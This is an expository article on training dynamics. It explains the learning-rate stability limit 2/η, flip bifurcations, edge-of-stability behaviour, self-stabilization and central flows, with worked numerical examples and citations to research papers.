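# Stability regimes and critical thresholds in neural network training

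## Neural network training as a repeated update rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Training is the search for weights that make the outputs good. In nearly all training, a computer measures the network's error on some examples, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process from the new weights, often hundreds of thousands of times.

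A rule that takes the current state of something and returns its next state defines a dynamical system. Mathematicians have studied such systems for more than a century, and a small change in one setting can switch a system from settling down to oscillating, or from oscillating to chaos. Changes that look similar occur in neural network training. A run can be stable at one learning rate, while at a slightly larger one its error jumps around or grows without limit. If the mathematics carries over, it should help practitioners tell such settings apart before a run starts, or at least before it has used up its computing time.

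### The update rule and its settings

The number that training lowers is the loss, L. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, write it as an average, over the training examples, of the distance between the network's output and the correct one. A loss of zero means that the network fits every training example exactly. The gradient, ∇L, collects the slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

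θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

θ stands for all the weights, t counts the updates, and η is the learning rate, or step size, which scales each update. The right-hand side is a map that takes one set of weights to the next. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that a language model contains two more maps of this kind, since each layer transforms the previous layer's output and each generated word feeds into the choice of the next. Of the three, only the training map changes the weights.

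Each update with the exact gradient requires a pass over all the training data, so most people estimate the gradient from a minibatch, a small random subset of the examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An epoch is one full pass through the data. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 updates. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a more realistic example in which 90 epochs on 1.28 million images, in minibatches of 256, take 450,000 updates. The same number of full-batch updates would take 5,000 times as much computation.

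Many runs also use weight decay, with coefficient λ_W, which shrinks every weight a little at each update. In the form that *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) gives for SGD, the update multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ_W and then subtracts the gradient step. With η = 0.1 and λ_W = 0.01, decay alone shrinks each weight by a thousandth per update. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), the original statement of this separate shrinking step, uses the factor 1 − λ_W instead. Comparing settings across experiments requires knowing which factor the software uses, because with 1 − ηλ_W, changing the learning rate also changes the amount of decay.

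Finally, each run has a seed, a single number that determines the output of the random number generator. The computer uses this generator to choose the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs with different seeds but otherwise identical settings start from different weights and go through the data in a different order.

### The stability limit on a quadratic loss

A fixed point of a map is a state that the map leaves unchanged. The fixed points of gradient descent are the weights at which the gradient is zero, which include every minimum of the loss. Training can settle at a minimum only if small deviations from it die out. This depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of the map's derivatives, which gives the effect of one update on a small deviation. For gradient descent, the Jacobian is the identity matrix minus the learning rate η times the Hessian, the matrix of second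 derivatives of the loss, which describes how strongly the loss curves in each direction.

One weight is enough to see how this works. Take the loss L(x) = ½λx², a parabola with its minimum at zero and curvature λ. Its slope at x is λx, so one update gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλxₜ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ

Every update multiplies the deviation by the same number, the multiplier 1 − ηλ. The deviation dies out when the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which for positive η and λ means ηλ < 2. With λ = 10 the critical learning rate is 0.2:

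| Learning rate η | Multiplier 1 − ηλ | Size of a deviation of 1 after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 (after one update) |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 117 |

At learning rates between 0.10 and 0.20, each update overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before, while above 0.20 it lands farther away. Raising the learning rate by about a tenth, from 0.19 to 0.21, turns a deviation that dies out into one that grows 117-fold. The formula gives this threshold before any training run.

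*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reviews the standard result that, with many weights, the deviation along each eigenvector of the Hessian evolves as it would on a one-weight parabola whose curvature is the matching eigenvalue. The paper's example has curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, and both deviations shrink. At η = 0.11 the multiplier in the steep direction is −1.2, so the run diverges even though the deviation in the gentle direction still shrinks.

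The direction with the highest curvature therefore sets the stability limit for the whole network. Its curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is called the sharpness, and λ will also denote it in the many-weight case. The stability limit of plain gradient descent is a sharpness of 2/η. The same example shows the drawback of using a tiny learning rate to ensure stability. At η = 0.09, each update removes only 9 percent of the deviation in the low-curvature direction, and a smaller learning rate would remove less. Weight decay has little effect on stability. Under plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to adding ½λ_W‖θ‖² to the loss, which raises the curvature in every direction by λ_W, usually a small amount compared with the sharpness.

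### Bifurcations, phase diagrams and Lyapunov exponents

A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's long-run behavior when a parameter passes a critical value. On the parabola with λ = 10, one happens at η = 0.2. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives the general test, which is to find the parameter value at which an eigenvalue of the Jacobian reaches magnitude 1. If that eigenvalue is −1, as it is here, the change is a flip bifurcation, which can create an oscillation between two points. Nothing stabilizes such an oscillation on a pure parabola, but on a real loss the outcome depends on how the curvature changes away from the minimum.

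A phase diagram is a map of the possible settings, divided into regions by the behavior they produce. For the parabola, one can draw it by hand, with η on one axis and λ on the other. The curve ηλ = 2 separates convergence from divergence, and within the convergent region, ηλ = 1 separates steady convergence from convergence with overshooting. For neural networks, researchers mostly have to fill in the diagram by running many experiments.

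The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate per update, on a logarithmic scale, at which two nearby trajectories separate. On the parabola it equals ln|1 − ηλ|, or about −0.105 at η = 0.19 and +0.095 at η = 0.21. A positive exponent limits how far ahead a trajectory can be predicted. By Farid's estimate, a difference of size δ reaches size one after about ln(1/δ) updates divided by the exponent, so at 0.095 a difference of one part in a million takes about 145 updates. A trajectory is chaotic if the exponent is positive and the trajectory stays bounded. The parabola at η = 0.21 is not chaotic because the weight diverges to infinity.

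### Why real training departs from the textbook case

Some models, such as linear regression, have an exactly quadratic loss, with the same curvature everywhere. Their learning-rate limit can therefore be calculated before the first update. Dive into Deep Learning fits a linear regression to 1,500 wind-tunnel noise measurements. The largest curvature, calculated from the data, is 2.10, which gives a limit of about 0.95 on the full-batch learning rate.

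The curvature of a neural network's loss changes as the weights move. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studies a one-weight example, the loss ¼(x² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1 and curvature 3x² − 1. With η = 0.5, the stability limit on the curvature is 4. The curvature at each minimum is 2, well below the limit. At x = 2 it is 11, far above the limit, yet a run that starts there lands exactly on the minimum at −1 after one update. A run that starts beyond about 2.24 diverges. The condition ηλ < 2 at a minimum describes how runs behave close to that minimum, but does not determine whether a run that starts farther away will reach it.

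In real networks, the sharpness can change greatly during training. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG, a standard image-recognition network, with steps small enough to approximate continuous motion, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. The limit on the learning rate therefore fell from about 0.32 to about 0.0009. A learning rate chosen just inside the initial limit would have been about 350 times too large at the peak.

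This upward creep also blurs the moment of crossing. The parameter is fixed in a textbook bifurcation, but here the sharpness drifts through the limit while the learning rate usually stays constant. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) treats the crossing as a dynamical bifurcation, in which the instability becomes visible only after a delay. The table above explains the delay. Fifty updates with a multiplier of −0.9 shrink a deviation to 0.005 of its size, and if the multiplier then changes to −1.1, the deviation needs another 55 updates to return to its original size. During those 55 updates, the system is unstable but the loss looks fine. Noise shortens the delay because it keeps the deviation from becoming so small.

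Minibatches are the main source of noise. With them, the one-weight update becomes (1 − ηλ)xₜ minus η times a random error, and the weight keeps fluctuating around the minimum. Dive into Deep Learning derives the variance of these fluctuations as ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)), where σ² is the variance of the error. For λ = 10 and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.01 at η = 0.10 and 0.19 at η = 0.19. Nearly doubling the learning rate makes the variance 19 times as large, even though both rates are within the stability limit. The calculation assumes noise of constant strength, which real gradients do not have, but it shows that a run can become noisy well before it becomes unstable.

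Practitioners also change the learning rate on purpose, and most long runs follow a schedule. A common schedule raises the rate from near zero (the warmup), holds it, and then lowers it (the decay). The stability limit, 2/η, therefore starts very high, falls to its lowest value at the peak learning rate, and rises again during the decay. Two runs with the same peak learning rate but different schedules can reach the limit at different points in training, or one may never reach it.

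Bifurcation theory describes long-run behavior, but training runs are finite. A multiplier of −1.001 is unstable by the theory's definitions, yet over 300 updates it enlarges a deviation by only 35 percent. Comparisons between learning rates therefore have to account for the length of the run. When Farid tried 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4 on a very small transformer (the type of network behind language models), the smallest got ten times as many updates as the large ones, because slow settings need more updates for a fair comparison.

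### Divergence, roughness and learned behavior

"Safe" may refer to any of three outcomes of a setting, which are less closely linked than one might expect.

The crudest test is whether the loss diverges, which requires a cutoff. Farid counts a run as diverged if the loss exceeds 50 or stops being a finite number. The task was to predict one of 12 symbols, where uniform guessing gives a loss of about 2.5, so a run with a loss of 50 has clearly failed. Sharpness above 2/η cannot replace this test, because many networks train at the edge of stability, where the sharpness stays near that limit and the loss still falls over the long run.

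A training run can converge even if its loss sometimes rises. In Hofmann's one-weight model, the minima are stable for every η below 1, and every run that starts within a certain distance of zero, except at zero itself, converges to one of them. But the loss falls at every update from all of these starting points only for η up to about 0.828. At η = 0.9, a run that starts near x = 1.27 converges even though its loss rises by 22 percent on the first update. A practitioner watching the loss curve would need some way to distinguish this harmless rise from the start of a failure.

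The loss curve may contain very little information about what the finished network does on new inputs. Chemnitz and colleagues consider networks with more weights than the training data can determine. A network with D weights must satisfy qN equations to fit N examples with q output numbers each. If D is larger than qN, and the network can fit the data at all, the solutions generally form a continuous set of dimension D − qN. For example, a million weights and 50,000 examples with ten outputs each would leave a set of 500,000 dimensions. Every point in this set has zero training loss, but the networks at two different points can give different outputs for an input outside the training data.

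The stability limit has some influence on which of these solutions a run reaches. Chemnitz and colleagues argue that, in that setting, the condition is better read as a filter on solutions than as a rule for choosing η, because gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η. They illustrate it with the two-weight loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)², whose minima form a curve. The sharpness along that curve is 2(θ₁² + θ₂²), which is 4 at the point (1, 1) and about 12.8 at (2.5, 0.4). A learning rate of 0.3 puts the limit at 6.7, so a run can settle at (1, 1) but not at (2.5, 0.4). If the network's output is θ₁θ₂ times its input, however, both points compute the same function, so the limit affects the final weights but not what the network does. In larger networks it may affect both, but a range of solutions still satisfies the limit, and which one a run reaches depends on the seed and the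 path. A network's behavior can also keep changing after its training loss is low. In grokking, for example, a network fits its training data early but performs well on held-out data only much later.

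## What happens when the learning rate passes the stability limit

On a parabola, any learning rate above the stability limit causes divergence, because each update multiplies the weight's deviation x from the minimum by the same factor, 1 − ηλ, whose magnitude is greater than 1. A real loss is not exactly quadratic, so as the deviation grows, the slope becomes smaller or larger than λx, and the next update overshoots by less or more than it would on a parabola. If the overshoot weakens with distance, the deviation stops growing at a finite size and the weight jumps back and forth between two points, but if it strengthens, the weight leaves the region around the minimum. Just past the limit, the second, third and fourth derivatives of the loss at the minimum determine which happens.

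### The flip bifurcation in one dimension

Put the minimum at zero and write L'', L''' and L'''' for the derivatives there, so that L'' is the curvature λ. Near the minimum the slope is about L''x + ½L'''x² + ⅙L''''x³. At the stability limit, η = 2/L'' and the multiplier is −1, so one update gives

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −xₜ − (L'''/L'')xₜ² − (L''''/3L'')xₜ³

The weight changes sides at every update, which makes it easier to follow every second one. Putting the formula into itself cancels the squared terms and leaves

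xₜ₊₂ ≈ xₜ − 2c₁xₜ³, where c₁ = [3(L''')² − L''''L''] / 3(L'')²

The cubic term pulls the weight back toward the minimum if c₁, the first Lyapunov coefficient, is positive, and pushes it away if c₁ is negative.

When the learning rate is slightly above the stability limit, ηλ = 2 + ε for some small positive ε. Two updates then multiply a very small deviation by about 1 + 2ε, so it grows. If c₁ is positive, the cubic term cancels this growth once the deviation reaches about √(ε/c₁), and the weight alternates between two points about that far from the minimum. The size of the oscillation therefore increases from zero in proportion to √ε. If c₁ is negative, nothing near the minimum stops the growth.

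Since the denominator is positive, the test is the sign of 3(L''')² − L''''L''. Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, used this quantity to prove that two-point cycles exist just above the limit. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, gave it the name in the title and proved that runs starting close to the minimum converge to the cycle. (One formula in Gan's later paper on bifurcations lacks the square on L''', but the definition of product-stability there has it.)

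A negative fourth derivative helps because the curvature then falls off on both sides of the minimum. A nonzero third derivative makes one side flatter and the other steeper, and it helps whatever its sign because the center of the oscillation shifts toward the flatter side. Many ordinary losses pass the test. Chen and Bruna show that the squared error of a one-weight model passes when the model is, for example, a sine, sigmoid, exponential or hyperbolic tangent.

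### One loss that fails the test and one that passes

*On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* (Mulayoff and Stich, 2026) compares two losses with the same curvature at the minimum, x²/2 + x⁴/4 and x²/2 − x⁴/4. Both have a stability limit of η = 2. For the first, L''' = 0 and L'''' = 6, so the test gives −6. In the paper's runs, training on this loss diverges as soon as η passes 2.

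Divergence can begin even before η reaches 2. For η between 1 and 2, each update on this loss multiplies the size of the deviation x by η − 1 + ηx², which exceeds 1 when x² is above (2 − η)/η. At η = 1.9, any run that starts more than 0.23 from the minimum diverges. At η = 1.99, that distance falls to 0.07. A run with any appreciable noise would therefore fail before η reached 2.

With the sign of the fourth-order term reversed, the test gives +6. Just above η = 2, the weight settles into a cycle between √((η − 2)/η) and its negative, or ±0.22 at η = 2.1. *Rod Flow* (2026), which models the oscillating pair of points as a rod moving in continuous time, gives the same amplitude. Mulayoff and Stich find further period doublings and chaos at larger learning rates, then divergence beyond η = 4. If the learning rate drops below 2 while the weight is still in a stable cycle, the oscillation dies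 out and the weight reaches the minimum. A run that spends most of its time above the limit can therefore still reach the minimum if its learning-rate schedule ends in a decay.

The double well from Hofmann's one-weight model, (x² − 1)²/4, also passes the test. At x = 1 its derivatives are L'' = 2, L''' = 6 and L'''' = 6, so the test value is 108 − 12 = 96 and c₁ = 8. At η = 1.05, where ηλ = 2.1, the formula predicts an oscillation of size √(0.1/8) ≈ 0.112. The exact cycle runs between 0.873 and 1.091, a half-width of 0.109. The loss alternates between 0.014 and 0.009 instead of falling to zero.

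Farid studied the same loss at higher learning rates. In the table, the first boundary of the two-point cycle and the last row are derived algebraically from the map, and Farid measured the rest.

| ηλ at the minimum | η | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | below 1 | settles at the minimum |
| 2 to about 2.47 | 1 to 1.236 | alternates between two points |
| from 2.48 | from 1.24 | cycles through four points |
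| near 2.58 | near 1.29 | cycles through eight points |
| from about 2.62 | from about 1.31 | no cycle of 64 points or fewer |
| near 3.2 | near 1.6 | irregular, begins to hop between the wells |
| above 4 | above 2 | almost every start diverges |

The two-point cycle covers a range of 0.47 in ηλ, and all the longer regular cycles fit into the next 0.15. For smooth maps with a single hump, successive ranges shrink by a factor that tends to 4.669, so an experimenter who has seen two doublings can estimate where chaos will begin. The experimenter can tell from the sign of c₁ what happens just above the limit, but not how far that behavior extends.

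That distance also depends on the update rule. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* analyzes rules that damp their own steps. With the damping used in the optimizer VRAdam, a stable two-point cycle that is symmetric about the minimum lasts up to twice the threshold learning rate, and without momentum, chaos begins at about 2.7 times the threshold. Under another rule, which the paper calls the quartic map, the cycle is stable at every learning rate above the threshold. The onset looks similar for RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026) proves that a stable two-point cycle grows out of the minimum if a single direction has the highest curvature and every weight contributes to that direction.

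### The first Lyapunov coefficient with many weights

With many weights, the oscillation begins along v, the direction of highest curvature. The obvious approach is to take a slice of the loss along v and apply the one-dimensional test to it. Chen and Bruna proposed this as a necessary condition for stable oscillation. Mulayoff and Stich show that it is sufficient but not necessary, because the other weights respond to the oscillation and change the curvature along v. Their exact condition is equivalent to a positive value of

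c₁ = (η/6) [ 3 Σᵢ (L'''[v, v, vᵢ])² / λᵢ − L''''[v, v, v, v] ]

The sum runs over all eigenvectors vᵢ of the Hessian, whose curvatures are λᵢ. The term L'''[v, v, vᵢ] measures how quickly the curvature along v changes as the weights move along vᵢ. The slice keeps only the term in which vᵢ is v itself. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so the slice can only underestimate stability.

Mulayoff and Stich's example has two weights and the loss ½x₁² + x₂²/10 + βx₁²x₂ + x₁⁴/10. Along x₁, the sharpest direction, the third derivative is zero and the fourth is positive, so based on this slice of the loss alone, the weights should escape for every β. But an oscillation in x₁ pushes x₂ to about −5βx₁², which weakens the pull on x₁ by 10β²x₁³, while the fourth-order term strengthens it by 0.4x₁³. The weakening is larger when |β| is above 0.2. In Mulayoff and Stich's runs, the weights settled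 into a two-point cycle above this threshold and diverged below it.

Because the formula divides by λᵢ, gently curved directions strongly affect the result, since a small force moves the weights far along them. Neural networks have many such directions, which may be one reason that stable oscillation is common in them. The theorem does not cover networks with more weights than their data can determine. Mulayoff and Stich require positive curvature in every direction, but these networks have directions with no curvature, for which the formula would divide by zero.

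### Drift along the set of minima

*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* fills this gap by separating motion along the set of such a network's minima from motion across it. The set is continuous, as in the examples of Chemnitz and colleagues. The loss is curved across the set, and the flip bifurcation happens there as before. The formula for c₁ still applies if the sum leaves out the directions of zero curvature.

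Along the set of minima, nothing pulls the weights back, so small pushes add up. If the oscillation has size p, two updates shift the weights along the set by about −ηp² times the gradient of the sharpness. The weights therefore drift toward flatter minima, and a larger oscillation makes them drift faster. Once they reach minima with a sharpness below 2/η, the oscillation dies out and the run converges. Because the oscillation lowers the sharpness that caused it, this is a form of self-stabilization.

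Gan's theorem makes this precise under five conditions:

- The loss has continuous fourth derivatives.
- At every minimum in the set, one direction alone has the highest curvature.
- The only directions of zero curvature are those that run along the set.
- At the minimum in question, c₁ is positive.
- The sharpness changes along the set at that minimum.

If the learning rate is exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at that minimum, gradient descent converges to some point in the set whenever it starts close enough to the minimum. The starting neighborhood includes minima that are slightly too sharp for this learning rate, so the result covers runs that start where the learning rate is above the stability limit. Classical convergence proofs require the learning rate to be strictly below the limit.

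*Product-Stability* analyzes the drift in a model with two weights, x and y, whose loss is a function l of their product. The sharpness at a minimum is l'' times (x² + y²). The product xy behaves almost as if it were a single weight trained on l with learning rate η(x² + y²), so this effective rate can start above the limit even when η is small. The product first moves quickly to the two-point cycle for its effective rate, then follows that cycle while x² + y² slowly shrinks, and finally converges. Song and Yun introduced the diagram used in this analysis in 2023. It plots the two cycle points against the learning rate. According to Gan, they assumed a loss that is convex, symmetric and flatter than a parabola. The condition that 3(l''')² − l''''l'' be positive is much weaker and allows binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for two-class problems.

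Gan also derives where the sharpness ends up, provided the run starts far enough above the limit:

λ ≈ 2/η − 3(l'')⁴η / [3(l''')² − l''''l'']

For the double well, with l'' = 2 and a denominator of 96, the predicted final sharpness is 2/η − η/2. At η = 0.01 this is 199.995, just below the limit of 200. By the same analysis, the excess above the limit shrinks by only about 0.01 percent per update at this learning rate, so halving it takes around 7,000 updates. A run that would eventually converge may still be oscillating when its computing budget runs out.

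For real networks, the theory's weak point is its assumption that c₁ is positive. Chen and Bruna checked the one-dimensional condition in multilayer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Gan reports positive coefficients in fully connected networks. But as Gan acknowledges, no one has derived the positive sign from first principles. The theory also does not explain progressive sharpening, which brings training to the stability limit. Its assumption of a single sharpest direction can fail, as in Farid's small transformer, where two to six eigenvalues were above 2/η at once. Practitioners also cannot compute c₁ before a run, because it depends on derivatives at a minimum that training has not yet reached.

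### Deriving 2/η without a minimum

The bifurcation argument begins close to a minimum. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives the same threshold from whole trajectories. The starting point is a function of two sets of weights, the edge coupling:

A(x, y) = L(x) + L(y) − ‖x − y‖² / 2η

Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero gives y = x − η∇L(x), which is the gradient descent update. Setting its derivative with respect to y to zero gives the update from y back to x. The points where both derivatives are zero are therefore the fixed points and two-point cycles of gradient descent. In a two-point cycle, the average curvature along the segment between the points must equal 2/η. For the double well at η = 1.05, the curvature is 2.57 at one end of the cycle and 1.29 at the other, but its average over the segment is 1.905, or 2/1.05.

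The edge coupling also yields an exact formula for the change in loss at each update. Let dₖ be the step at update k and rₖ the curvature along that step, averaged with more weight near its start. Adding up the changes over K updates gives

Σₖ ‖dₖ‖² (2/η − rₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K)

If the loss is never negative, the right-hand side cannot exceed twice the initial loss. If the run keeps taking steps of appreciable size, the sum of ‖dₖ‖² grows without bound, and the average of rₖ, weighted by squared step size, must approach 2/η. Litman trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images, at η = 0.5. Both the curvature along the steps and the sharpness leveled off near the predicted value, 2/η = 4.

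Whether training is forced toward 2/η depends on the condition on the steps, although Litman presents the result as showing that this happens from any starting point. For a parabola with λ = 10, η = 0.05 and a start at x = 1, the curvature is always 10 and the limit is 40, so the run stays far below the threshold. The formula still holds because the squared steps add up to only 1/3, and (40 − 10) × 1/3 equals twice the initial loss of 5. A run that converges quickly can therefore stay below the threshold throughout. For runs that reach it, the formula doesn't give when the curvature gets to 2/η or how long it stays there.

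The same approach predicts from the data when oscillation begins in a two-layer linear network that learns a target matrix. Litman finds that, whatever the network's width, period doubling begins at a learning rate of 1/σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix. In a small network of this type, the measured oscillation grew with the square root of the learning rate's excess over this threshold, as the theory predicts.

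### Deterministic training that behaves like a random process

So far, the loss has had one scale of curvature. In *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, Kong and Tao (2020) consider a smooth overall shape f₀ covered in fine ripples. One example adds ε sin(x/ε) and ε sin(√2x/ε), with ε = 0.01, to a tilted double well. The ripples are about 0.01 high, but their slopes are as large as those of the wells, and their curvature reaches 300, compared with about 2 at the bottom of a well.

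A learning rate of 0.1 is therefore far above the stability limit for the sharpest ripples and far below it for the wells. Each update jumps over many ripples and lands at an essentially arbitrary place on one of them, so the ripple's contribution to the gradient acts like a random error, although the method is deterministic. At very small learning rates, a run converges to the bottom of a single ripple. As the learning rate rises, this behavior changes through period doublings to local chaos, and eventually runs wander over the whole landscape. They diverge only when the learning rate also exceeds the stability limit for the wells.

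In the wandering regime, the weights over time approximately follow a Gibbs distribution proportional to exp(−2f₀/ησ²), where σ² is the variance of the ripple slopes. On a parabola with curvature λ, this gives a variance of ησ²/2λ. By the formula in Dive into Deep Learning, minibatch noise of the same strength gives the same variance when η is small, so a jittery loss curve does not prove that minibatch noise is the cause.

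Kong and Tao prove the parts of this picture separately. In one dimension, gradient descent is chaotic if the ripples are fine enough and η is below a certain bound. As the ripples become finer, the long-run distributions of gradient descent approach those of a process with true random errors, as long as they converge and do not collapse onto single points. If f₀ is strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount), that random process converges exponentially fast to a single distribution. The Gibbs formula also requires the ripples' slopes to have equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. For gradient descent itself, Kong and Tao have numerical evidence but no proof that runs from different starts spread out into the same distribution, and they give no rate. It is also unclear how well the model fits neural networks. Kong and Tao expect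 ripples there based on an intuition that noise in the training data would create them.

Measurements on a real network fit the statistical part of this account, although the training used minibatches. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, trained four VGG16 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. The weights followed very different paths, but the running averages of test accuracy converged to similar values. Their theory assumes that the long-run average loss on each example is the same from almost any initial weights.

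## Why training settles at the stability limit instead of diverging

In the examples so far, runs were above the stability limit because the learning rate was set high. Neural networks usually cross it through progressive sharpening, the rise in sharpness during training, and then stay near it. Litman's formula gives the average curvature required if a run keeps moving, but it doesn't explain why the run doesn't diverge. Most researchers now think a feedback loop prevents divergence, in which high sharpness makes the weights oscillate and the oscillation lowers the sharpness.

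### The experiments that established the pattern

Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent at fixed learning rates and measured the sharpness during training. Their main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At η = 2/600, the sharpness rose almost without interruption but stayed below the limit of 600 until the network had fitted 99 percent of the images.

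At η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, just as they would on a parabola. For about 215 updates, the oscillation was too small to affect the loss noticeably. Then the loss spiked, but the run did not diverge. The loss began to fall again, though unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

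The pattern held across a range of learning rates in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained with both squared error and cross-entropy. It also appeared in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. It holds in this simple form only for full-batch training, because minibatches change where the sharpness settles.

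Another test showed that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness leveled off, then cut the rate to 2/300 at update 6,000. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300.

When a classifier is trained with cross-entropy, the sharpness settles slightly but visibly above 2/η, whereas with squared error the gap is minuscule. With cross-entropy, the sharpness also usually falls below 2/η at the end of training, because the loss flattens and its second derivative shrinks as the network grows more confident in its correct predictions.

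Staying below the limit throughout is possible but slow. For the VGG whose sharpness peaked at 2227.6, training at a stable learning rate would have taken at least 16,622 updates, compared with 329 at η = 0.16. Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting the learning rate to 1/λ at every update, as textbooks recommend for a parabola. The loss fell every time, but this method did much worse than keeping the rate fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness.

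### Self-stabilization

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, reduced the feedback loop to two variables. Let x be the weights' displacement along the sharpest direction, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then, approximately,

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

The first equation is the parabola's update with a sharpness of 2/η + y, which gives a multiplier of −(1 + ηy). The oscillation grows when y is positive and shrinks when y is negative.

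In the second equation, α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. The x² term arises because a displacement x adds about ½λx² to the loss. Lower sharpness reduces this extra loss, so the gradient includes a term equal to ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness. Since x is squared, the effects of this term on the two sides of the oscillation add up instead of canceling. Gan's drift toward flatter minima has the same cause, but here ordinary descent keeps raising the sharpness again.

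For a numerical example, take η = 0.1, which puts the limit at 20, with α = 1 and β = 2. Start with the sharpness exactly at the limit and a displacement of 0.1:

| Update | Size of the displacement x | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 21.9 |
| 24 | 1.19 | 22.1 |
| 31 | 3.06 | 19.5 |
| 37 | 0.72 | 17.0 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 18.2 |
| 68 | 0.002 | 20.0 |

The sharpness rises as long as the displacement is below 1. By the time the sharpness starts to fall, the oscillation is already large and still growing, so the sharpness drops well below the limit. The oscillation then dies away, and the sharpness slowly rises again.

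The sharpness returns to its starting value over a full cycle only if the upward and downward pushes cancel. The average of α − ½βx² must then be zero, so the average of x² must be 2α/β. This is 1 in the example, and the actual average over the 68 updates is 1.01, even though x² ranges from less than 0.00001 to 9.4. A steady oscillation with x² = 2α/β and the sharpness exactly at 2/η would also satisfy both equations.

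When η√α is small, x and y move around this steady state in nearly closed loops, like predator and prey populations in a classic ecological model. In the example, where η√α is 0.1, the loops widen noticeably. The second cycle begins with a displacement of only 0.002, which gives the sharpness more time to climb before the oscillation can stop it. In Damian and colleagues' experiments on real networks, however, the oscillation settled at the predicted size after a few cycles, so some damping must come from terms that the two equations leave out.

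The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer transformer on SST2, a set of sentences labeled by sentiment. A version of the equations with changing coefficients closely matched the measured loss and sharpness. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it is not a forecast, because the coefficients depend on derivatives along the path of training. The proof covers a limited number of updates and a single eigenvalue at the limit. It also assumes progressive sharpening, because it requires α to be positive.

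The analysis also explains why the loss can fall over the long run despite its spikes. The loss at each update is approximately the loss at a slowly moving center plus x²/η. The center follows gradient descent restricted to weights with sharpness no higher than 2/η, and its loss falls steadily.

### Central flows

If only the long-run path matters, the individual cycles can be averaged out. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derived an equation for the average position w of the weights. The back-and-forth part of the gradient cancels in the average, but the push toward lower sharpness remains:

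dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇λ(w)]

One unit of time corresponds to one update, and σ² is the average squared oscillation. Below the limit, σ² is zero, which leaves gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent follows when its steps are tiny. At the limit, if ordinary descent would raise the sharpness further, σ² is again 2α/β, the only value that holds the sharpness at 2/η. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ², and finding it means solving an optimization problem at every step.

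The equation separates two effects of the learning rate. A larger η moves the weights along their path faster, but it also confines them to a region of lower sharpness, which changes the path.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on six small networks, including a convolutional network, a transformer and Mamba, a newer type of sequence model. The tasks were a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting problem. In a Vision Transformer trained at η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 around update 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached the same value around update 3,600. The central flow stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow moved steadily away. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillation in each direction, although the individual swings looked erratic.

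The flow predicts that the smoothed training loss is L(w) plus the total variance divided by η. L(w) can only fall, so it measures progress that the spikes may hide. Simulating the flow takes too much computation for large networks, but the paper suggests a moving average of the weights as a practical estimate of w. If the loss at the averaged weights keeps falling while the ordinary training loss jumps up and down, the jumps are probably just oscillation.

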